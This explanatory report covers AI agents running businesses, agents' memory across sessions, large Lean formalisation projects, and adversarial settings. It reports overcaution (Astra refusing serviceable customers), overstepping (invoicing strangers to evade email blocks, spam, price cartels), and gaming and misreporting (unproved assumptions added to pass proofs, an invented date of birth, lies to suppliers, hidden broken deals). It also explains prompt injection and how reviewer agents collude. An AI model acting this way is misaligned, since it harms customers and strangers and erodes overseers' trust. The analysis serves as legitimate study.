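Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the set-up. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agent in charge could launch further agents to help it. Four rules applied:

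- The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them.
- Customers had to be able to get refunds easily.
- The product had to reach the customer within 24 hours.
- The product had to be something the customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. Faisal writes that Andon Labs allowed no human help, but also that one model filed 21 requests for it and that models passed some tasks to a person. The models therefore probably did not work entirely without human help.

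All 15 businesses lost money. The table combines the results for each business on Andon Labs' own page with the revenue that Faisal reports.

| Model | Result of each business | Sales | Revenue | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Exhibit Volume −$18, Shack Atlas −$30, Nolan Drawing Office −$64, Jolly Take −$81, Gathered Portrait −$254 | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Tacky & Bright −$95, Translated by Tomorrow −$104, Rescheck Desk −$134, Santa Picked Up −$177, Same Day Funeral Programs −$503 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
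| Gemini 4 Neon | Pine & Crew −$130, ClearLoad −$265, Hearthwish −$273, Giltpost −$303, DayRun Print −$311 | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The total loss was $2,742 on revenue of $826. Spending was therefore about $3,570, less than a quarter of the $15,000 available, so none of the models failed for lack of capital.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, though many online services require this. It filed the 21 requests for human help. It applied the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers and passed up an actor who could have played Santa within the time allowed. Andon Labs said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". An agent that did nothing at all would have kept its $1,000 and beaten all three models.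 With so few businesses over so short a time, the ranking is weak evidence of how the models compare.

Astra sold nothing largely because its advertising budget was small. All 12 sales in the trial came through Google Ads. Claude Fable 5.2 spent about $156 per sale, and at that rate the $325 Astra spent on advertising would have brought in about two sales.

Claude Fable 5.2 sold more than the other two models combined, but it paid heavily for its customers. The next table shows how much each business paid for its customers, where spending is the loss plus the revenue.

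| Fable's businesses | Sales | Revenue per sale | Spending per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $169 | $420 |
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | $79 | $113 |
| The other three | 5 | $9 | $84 |
| All five | 11 | $63 | $156 |

The two businesses that brought in most of the money sold to people with a specific, urgent need. Rescheck Desk prepared the energy-code reports that builders need for a permit, and the other business printed or designed funeral programmes. Rescheck Desk came closest to covering its costs per sale. The $9 products had little chance of making a profit because only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something. At about 59 clicks per sale, a $9 product would have lost money if each click cost more than 15 cents.

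Faisal puts the typical conversion rate for businesses run by people at about 4%. Fable made 11 sales at a rate of 1.7%, which implies roughly 650 clicks. If 4% of those clicks had led to a sale at the same average price, Fable would have made 26 sales and taken in about $1,650, just short of the $1,711 it spent. This rough calculation ignores the cost of serving the extra customers, but it somewhat supports Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business, at least before counting the cost of running the models.

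Gemini 4 Neon worked most independently, completing tasks that the other two had passed to a person. It did this partly by making things up. It twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to invent a date of birth, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon's independence didn't help it sell. It spent about $1,410 across its five businesses and made one sale, for $128. At Fable's rate, the same money would have brought in about nine sales. Neon's products or advertisements must have been much less attractive than Fable's, unless it spent most of the money on something other than advertising.

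### What agents did without the rules

Another trial, a few months earlier, gave agents far more freedom. The only source for it is *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), by Bottleneck Labs, the company that ran the trial. Each of seven agents had $300 in a bank account, an unlocked computer, an email address and a way to take payments. The company told them to make as much money as possible, and the trial lasted 72 hours.

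The agents earned nothing, apart from $5 that one of them paid itself. They sent 2,797 emails, many of them to strangers. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from an internet forum and offered to rewrite their CVs, which drew public complaints. When email services blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too much, it switched to invoices, because the payment company would deliver them. It billed strangers $12,350 for unrequested reviews of their software. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. Almost every agent also chose to sleep for most of the trial, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight.

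The agents spent about $360 of their capital, but running the models cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent. Andon Labs has not published the cost of running the models for Make Me a Million-Bench. If it was similar per agent, including it would raise Fable's average loss per business from $203 to about $600. The two trials used different models and software, so the actual loss could be much higher or lower.

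### Why the businesses lost money

Finding customers was the hardest part for every business that had to do it. Claudius never had to, because it sold to colleagues who passed the fridge every day and could message it on Slack. It is also the only agent here whose business later made money. Andon Market and the café had street premises and plenty of press coverage, but people's curiosity wore off. The online businesses had neither passers-by nor a reputation. Bottleneck Labs counted 11 genuine visitors across all seven agents, and in Make Me a Million-Bench, visitors came through advertisements that cost more than they earned.

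Pricing caused most of the losses in the first phase of Project Vend and seems to be easier to fix. Showing the agent what it had paid for each item, and making it research prices before quoting them, removed many of the worst mistakes. Showing the agent its costs this way would not catch a related error with the $9 products. Their price may have covered the cost of making them, but it left nothing for the advertisement that brought in the buyer. An agent has to estimate the cost of advertising before it chooses a product. The Village's agents lacked the same kind of judgment when they compared ways of raising money.

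Some obstacles arise because an agent is not a legal person. It has no date of birth, so it cannot truthfully fill in a form that asks for one. It can give up, find a person to sign up, or lie, and the models in Make Me a Million-Bench differed mainly in which of these they chose. Astra's refusal to accept terms of service was a response to a similar problem, since it is doubtful that an agent's consent would bind anyone. People removed larger obstacles of this kind in advance by signing leases, opening accounts and employing staff. A more capable model would still face these obstacles, although changes in the law or in companies' sign-up procedures might remove them.

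Knowing the law is a separate skill, and agents can learn it. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius and its CEO were about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to employ people, also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Mona handled an unfamiliar legal system better. According to Petersson, its café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

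The rules of Make Me a Million-Bench made it harder to earn a profit. A new business with little money often finds its first customers by writing to them, and the ban on contacting strangers left advertising as the obvious alternative. The 24-hour limit excluded most goods that need shipping, and names such as Translated by Tomorrow and DayRun Print suggest that several agents built their whole business around the limit. But the ban had a good reason, since agents without one sent thousands of unwanted messages in Bottleneck Labs' trial. Those agents still earned nothing, so it is far from clear that the ban reduced sales for the models in December.

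Caution held back Astra in particular. Some of its refusals protected other people, and a company would want an agent to ask before it signs a contract, but Astra also turned away a customer it could have served in time, which helped no one. A clearer prompt could probably correct its misreading of a delivery rule. It is harder to write one that makes a model willing to spend money on uncertain sales without also making it careless about forms and promises. Neon was bolder than Astra and handled both forms and promises worse.

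### The same models in a simulated business

Claude Fable 5.2 turned $500 into an average of $9,628 over a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2. With $1,000 and real customers, it lost an average of $203 per business in three days. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude in the simulator, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in Make Me a Million-Bench.

Very few human start-ups make a profit within three days either. A founder spends the first days building something and telling people about it, and expects to earn the money back later. Similarly, after 77 simulated hours in Vending-Bench, an agent would normally have paid for its first order and sold little or none of it, so its balance at that point would be a poor guide to its year. Advertisers also have to pay for some clicks that don't lead to sales while they learn which searches bring in buyers, and Fable had only 650 clicks to learn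 from, spread over five businesses.

The reply explains the lack of profit better than it explains the cost of each sale. If an agent spends $156 to earn $63, more time increases the loss unless it finds customers at lower cost or earlier customers buy again. Repeat purchases seem unlikely for funeral programmes. A trial of several months could show whether the cost per sale falls with practice, but 77 hours is too short. The only human comparison Faisal reports is the 4% conversion rate, which describes businesses in general rather than people working with the same three days and the same rules.

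Andon Market and the café have been running for much longer. Many cafés run by people also lose money in their first year, and no human manager has run either place for comparison, so the losses alone don't show that the agents are worse than people. Early losses are less worrying when a new business is gaining customers, but in about seven months the café went from an estimated 50 to 80 customers a day to fewer than 10 purchases a day.

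The simulator used a formula for demand, so an agent never had to win customers. Project Vend hardly required it either, and success in the simulator eventually carried over there, with a good deal of human help. The agent running the Stockholm café could also order goods and handle suppliers, though wastefully, but it had to attract real customers who could drink coffee elsewhere.

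## Keeping a project going across sessions

In the Stockholm café, Mona kept buying supplies it had already ordered. A person who runs a café for a month remembers much of it without taking notes, but a language model does not, because its weights don't change while people use it. Whatever the agent knows about this particular café has to be in its context window. When text leaves the window, the agent loses it unless the agent or its scaffold saved a copy and brings it back at the right moment.

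Keeping a project going across sessions is a separate ability from doing the work well. An agent can choose a good supplier, write a clear order and get a fair price, and still place the same order again in a later session.

### Five remedies and what they lose

The simplest remedy is to summarise. When the record of a run approaches the size of the context window, the scaffold asks the model for a summary and replaces the older text with it. The model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need, so it can easily leave out quantities, dates and reasons. Once the original text is gone from the window, the agent has nothing to check the summary against and will treat any mistake in it as fact.

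The losses compound when a model summarises its own summaries. If each round has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the chance that the detail survives n rounds is 0.9ⁿ, which is 48% after seven rounds and 12% after twenty. For the detail to have an even chance of surviving 200 rounds, each round would need a 0.5^(1/200) chance of keeping it, about 99.65%.

An agent can also write notes to files as it works. A note preserves an exact figure that a summary might blur, but the agent has to think to write it and later to read it. Notes also go out of date. If a file lists Tuesday as the bread delivery day and the supplier switches to Thursday, the file stays wrong until somebody corrects it.

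With searchable memory, the scaffold saves everything and the agent searches it by keyword or by meaning. A search by meaning for "late staff" can find a rule about punctuality. However, the agent finds only what it searches for, and it may get back three versions of a price list with no sign of which one still applies.

At the end of a session, an agent can leave its successor a handover document with the state of the work, the decisions so far and the next steps. Writers tend to leave out whatever they take for granted, and often the approaches that failed, so the successor may try those again. METR's contractors took far longer than the regular maintainers to fix the same software, which shows how much working knowledge can be missing even when all the code is available.

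A more radical approach is to start a fresh agent with no account of the past and let it work out the state of the project from the project itself. In software, it would read the code, run the tests and look at the list of open bugs. It doesn't inherit its predecessor's mistaken beliefs, or the long record of past actions that seems to make agents drift from their goals. But it can learn only what the project's present state shows. An agent can learn a good deal from code, but it couldn't tell from a café's shelves that 3,000 gloves were already on their way.

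### An order placed twice

Suppose a café agent has a window of 200,000 tokens and uses 25,000 a day, so that the window fills in eight days.

1. On day 2 the agent orders 3,000 gloves for delivery on day 11. The supplier's confirmation takes up 300 tokens.
2. On the evening of day 8 the scaffold condenses the record to 2,000 tokens. The summary mentions that the agent opened accounts with suppliers and bought supplies for the opening, but not the gloves or the delivery date.
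3. On day 9 a barista reports that gloves are running low. The agent looks for an order on its way, finds none in its record and buys 3,000 more.
4. Both deliveries arrive, and the café has 6,000 gloves.

The summary is one hundredth the length of the record. If every part had shrunk equally, the confirmation would be three tokens long, barely enough for the item and the quantity, let alone the date.

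The agent reasoned soundly on day 9, given what it could see. When the record of an order is missing, an agent can't tell from its records whether the order was ever placed. More reasoning would not have helped, but searching the email account would have. A scaffold could prevent this error by keeping a list of open orders and showing it to the agent before every purchase. But the designer would have to decide in advance which facts matter, and a list of orders won't include a promise the agent made to a customer.

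Mona's purchases partly fit this pattern. Besides the gloves and canned tomatoes, Landymore reports four first-aid kits and 6,000 napkins. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected the limited context window, saying that once an old order is outside it, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". That could explain repeat orders, but not why Mona bought 3,000 gloves for a café with a handful of staff, or tomatoes the menu didn't call for, so poor judgment probably played a part too.

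Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, seems to have had the information it needed in storage but no reason to look for it until a person told it to. According to Stan, Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee kept arriving late. Over several months it issued warnings and arranged extra training, but it took no action under the contract. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

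### Tests with long histories

Many memory benchmarks test whether a model can answer questions about its past. In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave chat assistants long histories of conversations with a user and asked 500 questions about them. Some questions require facts from several sessions, some concern a fact that later changed, and some have no answer in the history, which the assistant should admit. The histories run to about 115,000 tokens in the shorter version and about 1.5 million in the longer one. Commercial assistants and long-context models were about 30% less accurate when they had to remember information across sustained interactions. The models tested date from 2024, so that figure is a poor guide to current ones.

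*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) tested whether agents given long texts piece by piece could find a fact, learn a new task from examples, understand the whole text, and discard old facts when newer ones contradicted them. None of the memory methods it tested mastered all four skills.

In tests like these, the agent can tell from the question that there is something to remember. Luna could presumably have answered a question about its attendance policy, since it recommended dismissal once it had looked. But a shop manager has to notice when a rule applies, even if nobody has mentioned it.

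Vending-Bench 2 comes closer to that, because nobody reminds the agent of a pending delivery and forgetting one costs money. The leading models work steadily through its simulated year, which is good evidence that notes and reminders can help an agent a great deal. But a vending business is easy to keep notes on, because most of what the agent has to remember fits into short lists of stock, prices, suppliers and open orders.

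### Learning after deployment

An agent would depend less on notes if its weights changed as it worked, an approach called continual learning. The main obstacle is that neural networks tend to lose earlier knowledge when they train on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) taught a model to rewrite a passage as study material and update its own weights on the result. Without access to the passages, it then answered 47.0% of questions about them correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages themselves. However, its answers about earlier passages got worse as it trained on new ones.

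Other systems learn without changing the model's weights. Voyager saved programs in a skill library, and hyperagents wrote plans for their later versions. Both are kinds of notes and have the same weaknesses, although Voyager saved a program only after it had worked once in the game.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Agents have nevertheless kept very large projects going in computer-checked mathematics. A proof in the programming language Lean spells out every step explicitly enough for a program, the proof checker, to verify it. Formalisation is the translation of an ordinary proof into such a language.

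Andrew Wiles published the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians expected formalising it to take years. In August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Claude model completed the formalisation in 11 days, as Anthropic announced in September. They wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, using about six billion tokens. If 50 agents had shared the work equally, each would have written about 120 million tokens, more than an agent typically writes in a full run of Vending-Bench 2.

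The first attempts failed because the agents, after some early progress, lost sight of the project's overall state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from a Columbia University laboratory, adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. These attempts contributed only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

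The agents succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform for collaborative formalisation. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that the platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and that nobody can edit a statement after publication. An agent facing a hard theorem can submit a proof sketch, which proves the theorem on the assumption that certain smaller theorems hold. Lean checks the sketch, and each smaller theorem becomes a problem that another agent can solve without knowing anything about the larger one. Once agents have proved all the smaller theorems, the platform marks the larger one as proved.

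The statements and the links between them form a graph of the whole project. An agent that remembers nothing can look at the graph, see which theorems are open and pick one. Anthropic found this particularly helpful against what it calls memory degradation. Every statement also has a description in ordinary language, so an agent can search for an existing result before trying to prove it.

Agents on the platform can also correct one another. In a smaller project, Chen and colleagues saw one agent base a sketch on a theorem that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added the missing condition, and the corrected theorem completed that branch of the proof.

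People did little during the Fermat run. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that they sometimes commented on priorities or cheered the agents on. They supplied none of the mathematics and wrote only one line of Lean, which states the goal. In a typical message, Tianyi Peng, the researcher who began the project, pushed for one particular theorem to be finished soon. But the agents built on a great deal of earlier work by mathematicians. They followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from two earlier formalisation projects.

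The agents also did planning that the graph could not provide. Before an agent worked on a statement, others usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false ones early. One agent had expected a lemma to take days, but on the fourth day another realised that it depended on a result that the project rated at months of work. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur, but the agents proved the last part that evening.

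*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) reported that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model had reproduced the formal proof with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the model formalised the theorem in 30 hours, and this is probably the same run. That is nearly nine times faster than in August, though many more agents worked in parallel. With a shared record this good, agents can come and go while the project continues.

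### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

In October 2026, Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, took on a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, and parts of it rely on unstated conditions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and that the project produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

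People had a much larger role in this project than in the Fermat run. The team began with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Agents claimed tasks from a public list and could hand unproved prerequisites to other agents. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles, and engineers kept the system running. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 contributors, including themselves, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

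Early in the project, agents often completed a task by adding an assumption that nobody had proved. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted these proofs because the conclusions followed from the assumptions. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines of code that depended on these assumptions.

Progress nearly stopped on 13 October, when dozens of agents kept writing proofs but the team completed only one milestone task. The remaining problems contained many smaller unsolved ones, and the agents struggled to judge how many key steps they had covered or how far they were from the goal. The staff broke the work into smaller, clearer tasks and required agents to explain how their partial results would combine into the theorem they needed.

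The agents also found faults in the published mathematics, including a serious one in a 1986 argument by John Walter. Walter had assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups always leads back to the same family, and an agent found a case where it doesn't. Axiom consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the key idea for another route came from a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976. Agents then worked out and formalised a new theorem that completed this route, which helped the project past an obstacle nobody had planned for. The company's mathematicians later found a shorter route that didn't need the theorem.

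A team including researchers at Tsinghua University had already used a system called FormaTheoria to formalise four major theorems on the way to the classification. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the system's longest single run lasted 9.17 days and went through hundreds of rounds of context compression. Few details from the first day could have survived that many summaries unless the system also stored them elsewhere. FormaTheoria records both successes and failed approaches in a map of the proof, so that it doesn't repeat the failures. When it finds something doubtful, it stops and refers the question to a person.

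### How a proof checker stands in for memory and judgment

Once Lean has accepted a theorem, an agent can rely on it in any later session, without knowing who proved it or how many attempts failed. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes in general terms how this lets people break a problem into small chunks and reassemble the solutions with confidence. A note in a café's files that someone has ordered gloves is less reliable, because the supplier may have run out or somebody may have cancelled the order, so the agent has to check.

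The checker also helps determine whether work is finished. Lean marks an incomplete proof, so an agent can't pass one off as complete. But Lean doesn't check whether a statement means what people intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. On Prove2Me, people therefore review a project's goal, definitions and milestones before work starts. To help them, an agent that hasn't seen the source translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the reviewer compares the two.

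The Fermat project needed less of this review, because its goal is one line long and software confirmed that it matched the standard Lean version. Lean also checked the whole chain of proof, so intermediate statements could be useless but could not make the final theorem wrong. Few goals outside mathematics are protected from earlier mistakes in this way. If an agent plans a shop's opening around a false belief about its customers, the shop can fail even if every later step goes to plan.

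Even in mathematics, a correct result may not be a good one. Most of the Fermat proof isn't yet in a form suitable for Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warn that a large formalisation effort, if done badly, would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

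Persistence may be mainly a matter of good records, which a café can keep too. The failed Fermat attempts support this, because those agents also had Lean but lost their way until they had a shared graph. Smaller projects also support it. On Prove2Me, six agents formalised a textbook in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines on two consumer subscriptions worth about $400. An earlier group had used 30,000 agents and an estimated $100,000 to produce 130,000 lines from another textbook in a week. Chen and colleagues caution that the difference may be due to the newer models as well as the platform, and that the two costs are not directly comparable.

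Better records would probably have stopped many of Mona's repeated orders, and a reminder tied to late arrivals might have led Luna to check its policy months earlier. But a business's records are harder to keep accurate than the mathematicians' graph, because Lean checks every entry in the graph, while a list of open orders is only as reliable as the emails it is based on. A supplier who writes that the goods are on their way may be mistaken or lying.

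## Acting where other parties work against the agent

A supplier who lies about a delivery is harder for an agent to deal with than one who is merely late, because the liar may invent a tracking number if the agent starts asking for them.

Most bounded tasks have no party working against the agent. The conversion rules in munge_data stay the same however many scripts the agent tries. In a passive environment, a plan *a* has a fixed value, u(a), so the agent can find a good plan by trial and error and then keep using it. When another party adapts, the value becomes u(a, r(a)), where r(a) is that party's response to the plan. A price of $2.40 may be best for a vending machine with no competitors, but poor once the owner of a nearby machine notices it and charges $2.30.

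Rare mistakes also do more damage when other parties can adapt. Suppose a shop agent handles 99% of requests sensibly and gives goods away for the other 1%. If customers ask for things at random, the shop loses a little stock. But a customer who finds a request that works can repeat it every day and tell colleagues about it. The average success rate that most task suites measure is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do against someone looking for its weak points.

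The other parties may be people who manipulate the agent, rivals who compete with it, or defenders who try to stop it. Skill at resisting manipulation may not go together with skill at competing. For example, an agent that resists every trick may still lose to a cheaper competitor. Most of the evidence on defenders comes from security tests, in which the agent is the attacker.

### Shop agents and their customers

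Anthropic employees tried to make Claudius, the agent in their office shop, misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. Anthropic reports that it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. It did much worse against people who wanted a bargain. Customers talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to get it to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

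A request for a small discount is harder to recognise as something to refuse than a request for a dangerous recipe, because it is friendly and does damage only when the agent grants hundreds like it.

After the "CEO" agent joined the shop in the project's second phase, giveaways fell by half, in addition to the 80% drop in discounts. But store credits doubled and refunds tripled. Anthropic counted more than 100 times that the CEO refused lenient treatment, which implies at least 800 approvals. The fall in discounts overstates the improvement, because the shop loses the whole price on a full refund and only a quarter of it on a 25% discount.

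When customers tired of asking for deals, they tried other tricks. One employee told Claudius that their entire part of the company had voted to name the CEO agent "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius believed this without evidence. When the same employee proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO, and the project's staff had to reinstate the CEO agent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* treats this as a more serious failure than Claudius offering a security guard an illegal wage. That seems right, because the shop relied on the CEO's approval to control its spending, and anyone who could pose as the CEO could have approved their own discounts.

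A second agent is also a weak check when it runs on the same model, as this CEO did, because the same arguments may fool both. If two reviewers each miss 10% of dishonest requests and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If they always miss the same requests, 10% get past both, which is no better than having one reviewer.

Anthropic then gave reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* control of a shop agent so that outsiders could test the set-ups from both phases. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel*, the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish. These purchases ruined the business, even though this agent also had a CEO agent above it. Journalists looking for a story are unusually determined customers, but an agent that managed a large budget would attract people with stronger motives.

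These trials used models from 2025, and newer ones may resist such pressure better.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Claudius's customers talked to it openly, but in prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads for another purpose, such as a web page, email or document. A page about office chairs might include an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any AI reading the page to recommend a particular brand. The agent may follow the instruction without its owner ever seeing it.

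The attack works because a language model receives the owner's instructions, the supplier's email and the hidden sentence as text in one context window, and has to work out which to obey. Agents run a greater risk than chatbots because they read much more material from strangers and can act on it, for example by sending a payment.

AI companies also test for jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra more robust over longer runs, according to the model's safety documentation. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't measure how often prompt injection succeeds. A model can recognise a jailbreak because the request itself is forbidden, whereas an injected instruction may be for something ordinary, such as a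 change of delivery address, that is wrong only because of who is asking.

In either kind of attack, a low success rate can give false comfort. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
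| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The first row uses the share of jailbreak requests that Astra did not refuse. At that rate, six independent attempts would have a 41% chance of at least one success, the same as a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can easily send more emails, and an agent that runs a business has to keep reading them. To keep the risk from 100 attempts below 5%, a developer would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%.

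Real attempts are not independent. A message that failed once will often fail again, in which case 100 copies of it are hardly more dangerous than one. But attackers can learn from their failures and write better messages, and a message that works on one agent may work on every other agent that runs on the same model. The formula is therefore best read as a warning about scale rather than a forecast.

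An owner can also limit what a successful attack achieves. Because a person handled every payment to suppliers, a manipulated Claudius could ask for a foolish purchase but couldn't complete it alone. Such limits work however often attacks succeed, but they reduce the agent's autonomy, and they fail if the person approves requests without reading them. Suspicion can also hurt an agent's performance, and Claude Fable 5.2's wariness of suppliers and customers may partly explain its modest result in Vending-Bench 2.

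### Rivals at the same location

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' simulator, several agents run vending machines at the same location for a year and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they emailed under pseudonyms in the July contest.

In September, Andon Labs ran four games between three new models, which had each also played alone six times.

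| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against rivals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

GPT-6 Sol, the best solo player, also won three of the four competitive games. But its lead over Opus 5.5 shrank from $5,193 in solo play to $2,436 in competition, and Grok lost its solo lead over Opus. Four games are too few to make the $164 gap between Opus and Grok meaningful. The results suggest that skill at running a business carries over only partly to a market with rivals.

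An agent can respond to a rival by cutting prices or by agreeing not to. In July, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol then proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

Whether that was clever depends on how the rivals respond. Suppose the three machines together sell 30 bottles a day, and buyers always choose the cheapest. Under the agreement, each machine sells 10 bottles at a profit of 65 cents and earns $6.50 a day. By undercutting, Sol sells all 30 at a profit of 64 cents and earns $19.20, a gain of $12.70. If the rivals retaliate the next day and the price war drives the price down to $1.60, each machine earns $1 a day. Sol then earns $5.50 a day less than under the agreement, which wipes out its gain by the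 third day of the war. Real buyers don't all switch machines for one cent, so both the gain and the retaliation would be smaller, but undercutting could still lose Sol money within a week.

Andon Labs counted 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site citing TechCrunch. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals kept undercutting its prices. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without any instruction, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Claude Fable 5 had made a similar plan in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its reasoning about locking a competitor into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

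Some of this is sophisticated strategy, since a wholesaler who controls a rival's supplies has less to fear from the rival's next move. Such conduct would also expose a real company to prosecution for price fixing. The models differ a great deal in how often they collude, even within one family. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time.

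Opus 5.5 was less scrupulous with suppliers. In one solo run, it multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged those lower prices. This counts as a lie under Andon Labs' definition, which requires either that the true figure was in the model's context window or that the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

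Ordinary safety tests may miss this conduct. Days before the July results appeared, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. TechFeed notes that Anthropic measured this in a standard auditing environment, whereas the Arena rewards an agent for beating its rivals. The models may also have behaved worse because they took the Arena for a game, but Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that models distinguish simulations from real business as reliably as people do.

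Agents can also keep colluding after the reward for it ends. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that check each other's work under a rule they can't satisfy, while a reward favours acceptance. The pairs learned to approve work that neither had verified. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point and resumed it with one thing changed. Pairs that were told the reward had stopped still accepted unverified work. When a new agent replaced one of the two while the reward was in force, the new pair colluded too, even if the new agent was a different model. Without the reward, the new agent never colluded, but the remaining agent kept approving unverified work.

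Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion in every case, but wiping only part of it often did not. The notes that keep a long project going can therefore also keep collusion going. The most practical remedy was to repair the channel whose fault had caused the collusion. After that, the former colluders rejected faulty work as reliably as fresh agents did.

In all these contests the other party was another language model. People bargain differently, and Claudius's customers exploited its politeness in ways that a rival agent might not try. A high score in the Arena is therefore weak evidence that an agent could negotiate well with an experienced human buyer.

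### Networks built to keep the agent out

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The agents were told to gain administrative control of the research systems but received no plan for doing so.

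*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time, though 12 successes don't prove that a model always succeeds.

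| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

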